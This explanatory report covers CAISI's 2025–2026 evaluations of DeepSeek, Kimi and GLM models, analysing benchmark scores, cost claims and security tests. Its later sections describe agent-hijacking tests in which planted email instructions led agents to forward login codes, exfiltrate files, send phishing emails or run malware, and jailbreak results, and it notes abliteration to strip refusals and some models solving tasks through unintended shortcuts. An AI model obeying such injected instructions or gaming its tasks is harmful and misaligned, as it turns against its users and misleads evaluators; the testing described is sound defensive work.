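# CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek and other Chinese AI models, 2025 to 2026

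## What CAISI is and why it began testing Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a US government office that tests AI models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the Department of Commerce. Between September 2025 and September 2026, CAISI published six evaluations of models from three Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models). CAISI calls these "PRC models", after the People's Republic of China.

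American companies let CAISI test their models under voluntary agreements. CAISI's publications show no such agreements with the Chinese companies, and in most cases it downloaded the model and ran it. The evaluations are therefore a reasonable test of how much a government tester can learn without the developer's help. Their purpose is less clear, because CAISI has orders both to look for dangerous flaws in foreign AI and to keep track of who is ahead.

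### From safety institute to CAISI

CAISI started in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, also within NIST. The institute had no power to regulate, so it relied on companies' consent. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with it in August 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a reference page with a machine-written summary. NIST's list of the office's publications includes two joint evaluations with the UK's AI Safety Institute, both done before the models' release.

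On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists six tasks for the renamed office. CAISI would write guidelines on AI security and help industry draw up voluntary standards. It would also make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for national-security risks, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Two tasks dealt with foreign AI. CAISI would assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. It would also look for security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off.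 The fifth task was to coordinate with other agencies, including the Department of Defense and the intelligence community. The sixth was to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and work for US dominance of international AI standards.

The word "safety" appears in the statement only as part of the old name. Observers disagreed about how much that mattered. In an opinion piece a month later, Carvao (2025) saw the renaming as a turn away from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability, toward innovation, speed and global competitiveness. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie reported the opposite reading, that the institute's core mission would continue under a new name. The task list partly supports both readings. The institute kept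 testing models with the companies' consent, but the tasks about adversaries, competition and dominance of standards fit Carvao's account better, and the evaluations of Chinese models grew out of those tasks.

The office has since taken a third name. It was using the abbreviation CAISSI by November 24, 2026, when NIST published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), a request for public comment. The office's home page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISI)*, repeats the June 2025 mandate almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a NASA explainer since revised, attributes NASA's own change of wording to Executive Order 14434 of September 29, 2026. The office published all six evaluations of Chinese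 models before that order, under the name CAISI.

### Open weights and the two ways to test a model

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful output. The leading American companies keep the weights of their best models private. Users send prompts to the company's servers through an application programming interface (API), and the company can monitor the traffic, block requests or close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights. Anyone with enough computing power can then download the model, run it on their own machines and modify it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Journalists often call such models open-source, as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) does with GLM-5.2, though the developer may still keep the training data and code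 private.

Safeguards protect less against misuse when users can download a model's weights and run it themselves. System-level safeguards, the filters and classifiers that a provider runs around the model, are not part of the download. Model-level safeguards, the refusals that the developer has trained into the weights, are included, but a user who hosts the model can remove them, for instance by abliteration, which suppresses the internal signal that leads a model to refuse. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) therefore describes its misuse results as a lower bound, because CAISI measured only what prompting could get out of the model.

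CAISI used two ways of testing in that assessment because it compared GLM-5.2 with reference models, the American models that it tests alongside a Chinese one. A developer's cooperation can give a tester access before release and a version of the model with safeguards switched off, neither of which ordinary customers get. Switching off safeguards matters because a model that refuses to write an exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a software flaw, scores the same as a model that is unable to write one. CAISI therefore measured the capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview with their system-level safeguards disabled, although the public versions have them on. Anthropic had released Mythos Preview only to trusted cyber defenders (Fasano, Fleischer et al., *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). A cooperative developer can also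 answer questions, such as which settings suit the model or whether a strange result comes from the model or from a mistake in the set-up. However, a company that grants access voluntarily can attach conditions to it or refuse it.

Without the developer's help, a tester has to work out how to set up a model from public material. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud-based servers. It chose the version that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 to save memory, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own users. It followed the developer's published recommendations for other settings. For the mathematics tests, it also used a prompt from Z.ai that told the model how to lay out its answer. Scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without that prompt. To catch setup errors, CAISI reran two benchmarks on which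 Z.ai had reported its own scores and reproduced the results.

A third option is to use the developer's API as a paying customer would, but CAISI tested downloaded copies of the Z.ai and DeepSeek models instead. A downloaded copy stays the same from day to day, and the developer never sees the test questions. That privacy matters most for held-out benchmarks, whose tasks are kept private so that developers cannot train on them. But the copy may differ from the product that Z.ai's customers use, and CAISI warned that tests through the API could give different results, especially on security and safeguards. In CAISI's safeguard tests, the American models had their system-level filters on, as they do for the public, while the Chinese models had none, as they would for someone hosting them. This is a sensible way to compare the models as deployed, but a poor measure of how well each company trained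 its model to refuse.

### DeepSeek R1 and the first warnings

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. The company's claims to have built it cheaply and without the most advanced chips unsettled stock market investors by suggesting that American companies' lead might be less secure than they had thought. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, a 2025 commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, collects many of the security warnings that followed, though it argues for a national ban and selects its evidence to support one. Cisco, the networking company, found that DeepSeek's model blocked none of the harmful prompts in its tests. The security firm Check Point confirmed that criminals were using DeepSeek to write malware that steals login credentials. Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea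 blocked the app or banned it from government devices, and NASA and the US Navy told their staff not to use it.

Cisco's finding concerns the model itself, so it would apply to a copy running anywhere. The government bans mostly concerned the app, which stores users' data in China under Chinese law. A company that downloads the weights and runs them on its own servers need not send DeepSeek any data. Tests of a downloaded model, like those CAISI later ran, can therefore assess the model's vulnerabilities but reveal very little about the app's data risks. CSIS also urged the administration to keep a narrow federal role, at NIST or another agency, in evaluating the cybersecurity vulnerabilities of AI models. CAISI's eventual assignment included that role but was much broader.

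### What the AI Action Plan ordered

President Trump had asked in his first weeks in office for a new AI plan within 180 days, and the White House published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the announcement of the first evaluation, the agency restates the plan's order to CAISI: "conduct research and publish evaluations of frontier models from the PRC". Frontier models are the most capable ones of their time. Beside this order NIST sets four things that CAISI must assess:

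- how capable American systems and those of adversaries are
- the adoption of AI from abroad
- where the competition between countries stands
- whether adversaries' systems expose their users to security vulnerabilities or malign foreign influence

All four were already in the Commerce Department's June 3 statement, in nearly the same words NIST used, so CAISI had the job of assessing adversary AI before the plan existed. The plan added an instruction to evaluate Chinese frontier models in particular and to do it publicly. It took a different approach to American companies. According to NIST's summary, the president tasked CAISI with collaborating with leading developers.

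Searching for security vulnerabilities is clearly safety work. If an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, obeys malicious instructions hidden in an email, its user is at risk whatever the developer's nationality, and CAISI can run the same test on an American model. Assessing the state of international competition shows a government how its industry is doing, but not whether a model is safe to use.

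The other subjects are harder to sort. A capability score can measure a hazard if the capability is writing exploits, or competitive standing if CAISI converts the score into the number of months by which China trails. Adoption mainly concerns market share, but it also affects safety because a flaw does more harm in a model that millions of people use. Malign influence covers the risk that a model will repeat state propaganda to people who trust its answers. That risk bears on reliability, but an evaluator who checks only for Chinese Communist Party narratives will learn about only one government's influence. The same test results can serve both purposes, and CAISI's choice of comparisons and wording largely determines which one they serve.

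### The six evaluations

CAISI's first evaluation in the series was its broadest. Published on September 30, 2025, it tested three DeepSeek models and touched on every subject in CAISI's orders, from hacking ability to download counts. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* covered political censorship and adoption again that December, but CAISI published no later results on either subject for a Chinese model. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) covers only capabilities and cost. By the summer of 2026, CAISI was focusing mainly on cyber risk. The British institute, now called the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), joined CAISI for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and Fasano and colleagues date CAISI's cyber assessment of GLM-5.3 to September 17. NIST's publication list includes no later evaluation of a Chinese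 model.

CAISI seems to have used publicly released weights in most of these tests, but the evidence varies. CAISI described running DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on its own servers. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals* reports that the weights also ran locally in the September 2025 tests. Kimi K2 Thinking was an open-weight model when CAISI tested it, though NIST did not state how CAISI ran it. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026 and released the weights afterwards, so CAISI probably downloaded them too. Kimi K3 is the exception, because the joint assessment came out after Moonshot AI launched the model on July 16 but before July 27, its deadline for releasing the weights. The two institutes cited "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" as a reason for running only some of their tests, but did not explain how they had accessed the model.

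The GLM-5.2 assessment in the table is dated July 8, but it includes Z.ai's stock-market value as of July 17, so CAISI must have finished the published version later.

| Date | Model and developer | What CAISI tested | Public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (DeepSeek) | Capabilities, cost, agent hijacking, jailbreaking, political narratives, adoption | Yes, run locally |
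| December 12, 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | Capabilities in cyber, software, science and mathematics; censorship in four languages; adoption | Available; method of running not stated |
| May 1, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | Capabilities in cyber, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics; cost | Yes, run on cloud servers |
| July 8, 2026 (date on report) | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Overall and cyber capabilities, agent hijacking, safeguards against cyber and biological misuse | Yes, downloaded from Hugging Face |
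| July 23, 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI), with UK AISI | Cyber capabilities, and whether safeguards stopped cyber tasks | No, not yet released |
| September 17, 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Cyber capabilities | Available; probably used |

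## September 2025: DeepSeek's capabilities and costs

CAISI's first evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The DeepSeek models were R1, from January 2025; R1-0528, an update from May; and V3.1, released on August 21. The American models were Anthropic's Opus 4 and three from OpenAI: GPT-5, its best model at the time; GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper version; and gpt-oss, which has public weights. CAISI must have reached GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4 through an API, as it did with closed models in 2026, because their developers keep the weights private. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, incorrectly describes all seven models as running from local weights.

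The evaluation used 19 benchmarks, of which 13 measured performance and six dealt with security and political narratives. According to NIST, some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies. The full report is 69 pages long (Tom's Hardware, *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*, 2025). In December 2025, NIST reprinted the scores on eight of the performance benchmarks for every model except GPT-5-mini, alongside those of Kimi K2 Thinking.

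### How the tests worked

Five of the eight benchmarks are sets of exam questions. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and MMMLU tests general knowledge in many languages. GPQA has graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. For mathematics, CAISI adapted 58 problems from the Stanford Math Tournament (SMT 2025) and 30 from a mock version of an American high-school competition (OTIS-AIME 2025). The model works through each question in writing and gives an answer, which a program compares with the correct one.

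The other three benchmarks test agents. Cybench contains "capture the flag" challenges from hacking competitions, in which the agent must break into a system or examine files to find a secret string of text. In CVE-Bench, the agent must exploit a known flaw in software running on a server, and the grading program checks for a particular effect, such as a new file. In SWE-Bench Verified, the agent must fix real bugs reported in open-source projects, and a fix counts if the code then passes a set of tests.

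A language model cannot run a command by itself, so an agent test needs software that connects the model to its tools. The model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the output, and the model responds with another command until it submits an answer or uses up its budget. In 2026 CAISI used ReAct, a standard agent of this kind from Inspect, an open-source testing program that the UK AI Security Institute maintains.

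CAISI measures the budget in weighted tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and API providers charge by the token. Agents use far more tokens than chatbots, mainly because the software resends the whole conversation to the model at every step. A plain count would therefore consist mostly of repetition. NIST refers readers of its 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro to the 2025 report for the definition of weighted tokens, so the unit goes back to the first evaluation. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI gives the formula:

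weighted tokens = output tokens + 0.23 × unique input tokens + 0.02 × total input tokens

Suppose an agent writes 50,000 tokens and reads 100,000 tokens of distinct material, and resending brings its total input to 3 million tokens. Its weighted total is 50,000 + 23,000 + 60,000, or 133,000. CAISI's 2026 limit for SWE-Bench Verified was 500,000, so this agent would have used about a quarter of it. Like providers' prices, the weights are higher for output than for input and much lower for repeated input. Models with the same budget can therefore do roughly the same amount of billable work, whatever their developers charge. A model that reasons at great length uses up its budget sooner because its reasoning counts as output at full weight.

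Using the same software and budget for every model makes the comparison fair, but a model may do worse than it would in a set-up designed for it. V3.1 had a particular difficulty because, although it can answer directly or "think" first, DeepSeek's instructions for the model support tool calls only in the non-thinking mode. The testing company Artificial Analysis thought this would probably limit V3.1's usefulness as an agent substantially, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek's first hybrid model V3.1 outperforms its R1 reasoning model on benchmarks* (2025). GPT-5 could use tools while reasoning. This difference may partly explain why V3.1 came close to the American models on most exam questions but fell far behind on cyber tasks. If so, the low scores reflect a real weakness in the model as DeepSeek released it, but a later version could fix that weakness without being much better at reasoning.

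The test set-up also affects how CAISI's scores compare with developers' own. CAISI measured 54.8 percent for V3.1 on SWE-Bench Verified. DeepSeek reported 68.4 percent for V3.1-Terminus, a slightly revised version, according to a table in The Decoder's *Deepseek slashes API prices by up to 75 percent*. CAISI attributed such differences to agent software, token budgets, tools, randomness and dataset variations, according to a summary of its report by the trade site Daily Security Review, *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

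The exam-style tests, which need no agent software, support this explanation. V3.1 scored 79.3 percent on GPQA in CAISI's evaluation, while DeepSeek reported 80.7 percent for V3.1-Terminus. On MMLU-Pro, CAISI's score was higher than DeepSeek's, at 89.0 percent against 85.0. There is no sign that CAISI ran the model badly. NIST acknowledged in 2026 that CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers'. CAISI's scores are therefore useful for comparing the models it tested, but it would be a mistake to compare its figure for DeepSeek with OpenAI's own figure for GPT-5.

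### The scores

The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model solved. It includes R1 to show how much DeepSeek's models had improved since January.

| Benchmark | Field | R1 | V3.1 | gpt-oss | GPT-5 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Cyber | 26.7 | 36.7 | 42.2 | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| Cybench | Cyber | 16.7 | 40.0 | 49.5 | 73.5 | 46.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 25.4 | 54.8 | 42.6 | 63.0 | 66.7 |
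| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 87.5 | 89.0 | 85.5 | 89.8 | 90.2 |
| MMMLU | Knowledge, multilingual | 82.7 | 82.2 | 77.7 | 87.7 | 83.8 |
| GPQA | Science | 72.6 | 79.3 | 71.2 | 86.9 | 78.8 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 75.0 | 86.2 | 82.3 | 91.8 | 82.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 58.3 | 77.6 | 72.9 | 91.9 | 66.7 |

GPT-5 beat V3.1 on all eight benchmarks, though by less than one percentage point on MMLU-Pro. V3.1 scored higher than Opus 4 on GPQA and on both mathematics tests, by almost 11 points on OTIS-AIME. Opus 4 was strongest in software engineering and on CVE-Bench. If it had been the only American model CAISI tested, the report would have described V3.1 as ahead in some fields and Opus 4 as ahead in others.

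V3.1 had also improved a great deal on R1 where R1 was weakest, more than doubling its score on SWE-Bench Verified and on Cybench. Its scores on the two knowledge tests hardly changed, and R1-0528 was still slightly ahead on GPQA and SMT. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, emphasised this progress in *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025). It took the improvement as evidence that American controls on chip exports were insufficient and recommended broader ones. The scores show rapid improvement, but not which chips DeepSeek used or how it obtained them.

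FDD also concluded that DeepSeek was nearly level with the American models in science and mathematics. That is fair for MMLU-Pro but generous for OTIS-AIME, where V3.1 got 22 percent of the problems wrong and GPT-5 got 8 percent wrong. However, OTIS-AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference is about four problems.

The cyber results also rest on small numbers of tasks. According to figures CAISI published in November 2025, its agent tests included 40 tasks for Cybench and 15 for CVE-Bench, compared with 498 for SWE-Bench Verified. CAISI ran some tasks several times and averaged the results, which reduces the effect of luck but does not make 15 software flaws more representative of all the flaws an attacker might exploit. With a different 15, a model's score could easily have changed by ten points or more. GPT-5's lead on Cybench is better evidence, since it amounts to about 13 tasks out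 of 40. CAISI also found that some American models had solved a few of the agent tasks through shortcuts the test designers had not intended, which would have raised their scores somewhat.

### What "over 20% more tasks" means

NIST reported in its summary of the results that the gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model "solves over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model". The 20% is a relative difference, not a difference in percentage points. On SWE-Bench Verified, Opus 4 solved 66.7 percent of the tasks and V3.1 solved 54.8 percent. The difference is 11.9 percentage points, but Opus 4 solved 22 percent more tasks than V3.1 did.

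The same calculation gives a lead of 82 percent on CVE-Bench and 84 percent on Cybench. These figures roughly fit the range of 20 to 80 percent that Daily Security Review quotes from the report for software and cyber tasks. Tom's Hardware mistakenly applied that range to the American models' performance in general. The best American model's relative lead was 1 percent on MMLU-Pro, 7 percent on MMMLU and 10 percent on GPQA.

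Relative differences are a legitimate way to compare models, but they look larger when the weaker model's score is low, and they can change which gaps seem biggest. GPT-5's lead on OTIS-AIME was 14.3 points, more than Opus 4's lead on SWE-Bench Verified, but in relative terms it was smaller, at 18 percent compared with 22 percent. The gaps on cyber tasks, 30 and 33.5 points, are the largest in the table by either measure.

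The "best U.S. model" also varies by benchmark. It is GPT-5 on five of the eight and Opus 4 on the other three. This matters most in software engineering, where GPT-5 solved only 15 percent more tasks than V3.1. A company that can switch freely between American suppliers may reasonably care about the best score in each field, but one that wants a single model for everything would learn more from the GPT-5 column.

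### DeepSeek against the American open-weight model

Among the models CAISI tested, gpt-oss was the American alternative to DeepSeek for users who need to run a model on their own machines, which they cannot do with GPT-5 or Opus 4. V3.1 scored higher than gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks. It led by 12.2 points on SWE-Bench Verified, 8.1 on GPQA, and between 3.5 and 4.7 on the knowledge and mathematics tests. By the measure NIST used in its headline finding, V3.1 solved 29 percent more software engineering tasks than gpt-oss.

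OpenAI's gpt-oss led on both cyber benchmarks, by 9.5 points on Cybench (about four of 40 tasks) and 5.5 points on CVE-Bench (less than one of 15). These leads are weak evidence that it was better at hacking. The evidence that V3.1 was better at software engineering is much stronger, because its lead there was about 60 of nearly 500 tasks.

NIST accurately states in its detailed finding that DeepSeek lagged behind "the best U.S. reference models". In the opening summary of the same announcement, it drops the qualification and says DeepSeek's models lagged behind "U.S. models" in performance. On these eight benchmarks, DeepSeek did trail the best closed American models, but the leading Chinese open-weight model in the test was ahead of the American open-weight model on most of them.

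### How GPT-5-mini came out 35 percent cheaper

DeepSeek's reputation rested partly on its low prices, so the finding on cost was more surprising than the one on capability. NIST reported that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, for similar performance across all 13 performance benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5-mini.

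CAISI chose a smaller American model because it wanted one that performed about as well as V3.1, according to Daily Security Review. The outlet also says the report acknowledged limits to the comparison. GPT-5 would have been a poor choice because it costs more and performs better. Ticong reports that GPT-5-mini matched or beat V3.1. According to NIST, CAISI selected the American model for its 2026 evaluation of V4 Pro by excluding those that performed significantly worse than DeepSeek's or cost significantly more per token, which left only one.

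The 2026 page also explains the calculation, which CAISI calls end-to-end cost. CAISI takes the tasks that both models solved and counts the input and output tokens each model used on them. It multiplies these counts by the developer's separate list prices for input and output, then averages the result over the tasks. This figure matters more than the price per token to a customer who pays for finished work.

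A model with cheaper tokens can still cost more per task if it needs more of them. Suppose model A costs $1 per million tokens and model B costs $2. Model A reasons at length and makes several false starts, so it uses 60,000 tokens on a task and costs 6 cents. Model B needs only 20,000 tokens for the same task, so it costs 4 cents, a third less.

Ticong explains the DeepSeek result similarly, saying that V3.1 was cheaper on paper but lost its advantage through retries and extra passes, partly because it was slow and could take in only 64,000 tokens at once (its context length). This last part is doubtful because speed and context length depend on the server as well as the model. Google Cloud's *DeepSeek-V3.1*, the documentation for Google's hosted version, lists a context length of 163,840 tokens, so a limit of 64,000 must have come from how a particular host had set up the model.

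V3.1's list prices were not clearly lower than GPT-5-mini's either. From September 5, 2025, DeepSeek charged $0.56 per million tokens of new input and $1.68 per million tokens of output, according to The Decoder. GPT-5-mini cost $0.25 for input and $2.00 for output, according to LLM Stats' *DeepSeek-R1 vs GPT-5 mini*. DeepSeek's output was 16 percent cheaper, but its input cost more than twice as much. If both models used the same number of tokens, V3.1 would be cheaper only on tasks with about as many output tokens as input tokens, or more.

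Agents usually process many more input tokens than they produce as output. If both models used 100,000 tokens of new input and 10,000 of output, V3.1 would cost 7.3 cents and GPT-5-mini 4.5 cents, or 38 percent less. Discounts for repeated input would change these figures. On exam questions, output makes up most of the cost, and GPT-5-mini could be cheaper only by producing fewer tokens. The 35 percent average probably reflects both differences in token prices and differences in the number of tokens used.

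Output is also harder to check for closed models. CAISI can see and count every token when it runs DeepSeek's weights. OpenAI and Anthropic show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, according to Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*. Nous Research found that companies' separate counts of reasoning tokens were unreliable in many cases, and relied mainly on the total number of tokens in each response. This is a small problem for a cost comparison, because customers pay according to the company's count anyway.

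CAISI compared costs only on tasks that both models solved, which prevents a model from looking cheap because it gave up early. However, customers also pay for failed attempts, so CAISI's figure understates the cost per success of a model that fails more often. The method also favours easier tasks, because at least one of the two models is more likely to fail the hard ones.

NIST's heading for this finding, that DeepSeek models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models", was broader than the evidence, because the 35 percent figure comes from comparing one pair of models. Tom's Hardware went further and reported that the American models in general cost about 35 percent less to operate, which CAISI's figure does not support for GPT-5 or Opus 4.

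### The price cut on the day before publication

On September 29, one day before CAISI published its evaluation, DeepSeek released an experimental model called V3.2-Exp and cut its API prices by more than half, effective immediately (DeepSeek, 2025). The price per million tokens fell from $0.56 to $0.28 for new input and from $1.68 to $0.42 for output. The price of repeated input fell by 60 percent. In the company's own tests, V3.2-Exp performed about as well as V3.1-Terminus.

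The price cut was large enough to reverse CAISI's result. Every component of the price fell by at least half. If CAISI had used the prices from early September, and V3.2-Exp needed as many tokens as V3.1, GPT-5-mini went from costing 35 percent less than DeepSeek's model on average to costing at least 30 percent more. CAISI could not have tested a model released the day before its report was published, and its figure may well have been correct for V3.1 when tested, but anyone choosing a model in October 2025 would have been wrong to rely on it. In its next cost comparison, in May 2026, CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than the American reference model on five of seven benchmarks.

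Tom's Hardware suggested that the new release might make some of the test results moot. This was more true of the cost results than of the capability results. DeepSeek had reported only small changes in performance, so the large gaps in cyber tasks would probably have remained.

### What self-hosting does to the comparison

CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself, so it did not pay the company's prices for these tests. The 35 percent figure is based on the two companies' API prices, according to a news article that the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC republished. DeepSeek's list price does not apply to someone who runs V3.1 on their own machines.

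The cost per task then depends on the cost of the hardware and how busy it is. Suppose a company rents a server for $20 an hour. Each task costs 5 cents if the server completes 400 an hour, but 50 cents if it completes only 40, even with the same model and number of tokens per task. A company with a steady flow of work might run V3.1 for less than the price of GPT-5-mini's API, while a small user would almost certainly pay more. Staff to maintain the server would add to the cost in both cases.

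Users can also pay another company to host the model. Google began offering V3.1 from servers in the United States on August 28, 2025, a month before CAISI published its evaluation. By 2026, several smaller hosts were charging $0.15 to $0.25 per million input tokens and $0.75 to $0.95 per million output tokens, according to ModelCompare's *DeepSeek V3.1*, a price-comparison page. Those prices are well below what DeepSeek itself charged in September 2025, but the cheapest of these hosts accepted only about 33,000 tokens at a time. *DeepSeek Debrief*, from SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip and AI industries, argues that a host can reach almost any price per token by adjusting speed and context length. A single price is therefore much less informative for an open-weight model than for GPT-5-mini.

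Cost may not decide which model users choose. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief on Chinese open-weight models, describes users for whom being able to adapt a model and keep control of their data can outweigh a small gain in performance. For these users, the relevant competitor in CAISI's test was gpt-oss, but CAISI's headline cost figure compared V3.1 only with GPT-5-mini, which they could not download.

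## September 2025: tests of hijacking and jailbreaking

CAISI also tested how easily an attacker could use the models to cause harm through agent hijacking and jailbreaking. In agent hijacking, an outsider hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, and the agent acts on them, usually harming the person it works for. In jailbreaking, the attacker is the user, who words a prompt so that the model answers a request it would otherwise refuse. The harm usually falls on other people, such as those who receive a phishing email (a fraudulent message meant to steal passwords or money) that the model wrote.

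DeepSeek's models did much worse than the leading American ones in both the hijacking and jailbreaking tests. NIST reported that agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. The jailbreaking gap is still large between DeepSeek and gpt-oss, the American open-weight model in the evaluation, but the hijacking gap may be very small.

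### How the hijacking test worked

CAISI used AgentDojo for the hijacking test, according to Tom's Hardware. AgentDojo is an open-source testing framework from ETH Zurich, a Swiss university. It simulates four settings (an office workspace, travel booking, the messaging service Slack, and banking) and the tools an agent uses in each. CAISI already had experience with the framework. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post it published in January 2025 when it was still the AI Safety Institute, explains the method using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the example.

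Every trial combines a legitimate task from the user with a malicious task from the attacker. Suppose the user asks for a summary of the morning's emails, and one email contains an instruction to forward a login code to a stranger. When the agent opens the emails, the planted instruction enters the same input as the user's request. Nothing in that input reliably separates instructions the agent should obey from material it should only read. The attack succeeds if the agent forwards the code, even if it also writes a good summary.

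An agent that tries to follow the planted instruction but fails to complete it does not count as hijacked, so a low hijacking rate can reflect a lack of skill as well as resistance to the attack. This could have made the original R1 look more resistant than it was, because it was a weaker agent than the other models and solved only a quarter of the tasks on SWE-Bench Verified.

By January 2025, CAISI had added several malicious tasks of its own to AgentDojo. In one, the attacker tries to make the agent download and run a program from an untrusted address, which could give the attacker control of the user's computer. Others involve sending all the user's cloud files to a stranger, or sending a personalised phishing email to everyone the user is due to meet. In September, NIST reported similar behaviour from hijacked agents, which sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials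 in a simulation.

The results depend heavily on which attacks the tester tries. In the January experiments, the strongest existing attack succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11 percent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for that model, developing them on some user tasks and testing them on others. The best new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time. A tester who had tried only the existing attacks would have thought the model far more secure than it was.

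NIST did not say in its September announcement whether CAISI had tailored attacks to each model. If CAISI used the same attacks on all of them, the American models may have had an advantage, because their developers had already worked with CAISI on security. On September 25, five days before the DeepSeek evaluation was published, NIST (2025) announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had improved security as a result of CAISI's research and testing. Those improvements may not have affected the versions of GPT-5 and Opus 4 in the comparison. If they did, the gap would partly reflect CAISI's help to the American companies, though customers would still benefit from a model that resists known attacks.

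### Twelve times as likely

CAISI identifies the frontier models in the hijacking comparison as GPT-5 and Opus 4 in its full report, so the factor of 12 does not cover gpt-oss. The table lists NIST's figures alongside more detailed ones from the trade press. The figures for login codes and particular kinds of jailbreak request come from Ticong, and those for phishing emails sent by hijacked agents come from Daily Security Review.

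| Test | DeepSeek model | DeepSeek result | American result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking, average | R1-0528 | 12 times the American rate | Rate not in NIST's announcement |
| Hijacking, sending out login codes | R1 | 37% | 4% |
| Hijacking, sending phishing emails | V3.1 | 48% | 0% (leading model) |
| Jailbreaking, average | R1-0528 | 94% | 8% |
| Jailbreaking, phishing, malware and other restricted uses | DeepSeek models | 95–100% | 5–12% |

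A user cannot work out how often an agent will fail from the ratio alone, because "twelve times as likely" could mean 12 percent against 1 percent, or 60 percent against 5 percent. The ratio does imply that GPT-5 and Opus 4 followed no more than about 8 percent of the malicious instructions on average, since R1-0528 cannot have followed more than 100 percent.

The press figures suggest that the DeepSeek rates were also high in absolute terms, at least for some tasks. The 37 percent rate is about nine times the American models' rate for the same task, but Ticong attributes it to R1, not R1-0528, so it is not the rate behind NIST's headline. The two trade articles are also weaker evidence than NIST's own figures, and Ticong was wrong about how CAISI ran the American models.

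The method of averaging could also affect the ratio. Suppose one attack succeeds against a DeepSeek agent 40 percent of the time and another succeeds 30 percent of the time, while the American rates are 4 percent and 1 percent. The ratios are 10 and 30, which average 20. Averaging the rates first gives 35 percent against 2.5 percent, a ratio of 14. NIST did not say in the announcement which method CAISI had used. With American rates this low, a few more successful attacks on GPT-5 or Opus 4 could also have changed the ratio greatly.

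An average success rate can also hide large differences in harm, as CAISI pointed out in January when it reported a combined rate of 57 percent for five malicious tasks. The simplest task was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and the most complicated was to steal and delete the user's largest files and then send a ransom demand. An agent that often sends the email but never carries out the ransom attack is much less dangerous than one that does both, even if their average rates are similar.

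NIST's choice of R1-0528 favored DeepSeek, because it was the hardest DeepSeek model to hijack. V3.1 was newer and did better on most of the capability tests, so companies would have been more likely to choose it for an agent. If Daily Security Review's figure is right, agents running on V3.1 sent phishing emails in almost half of the attempts to make them do it.

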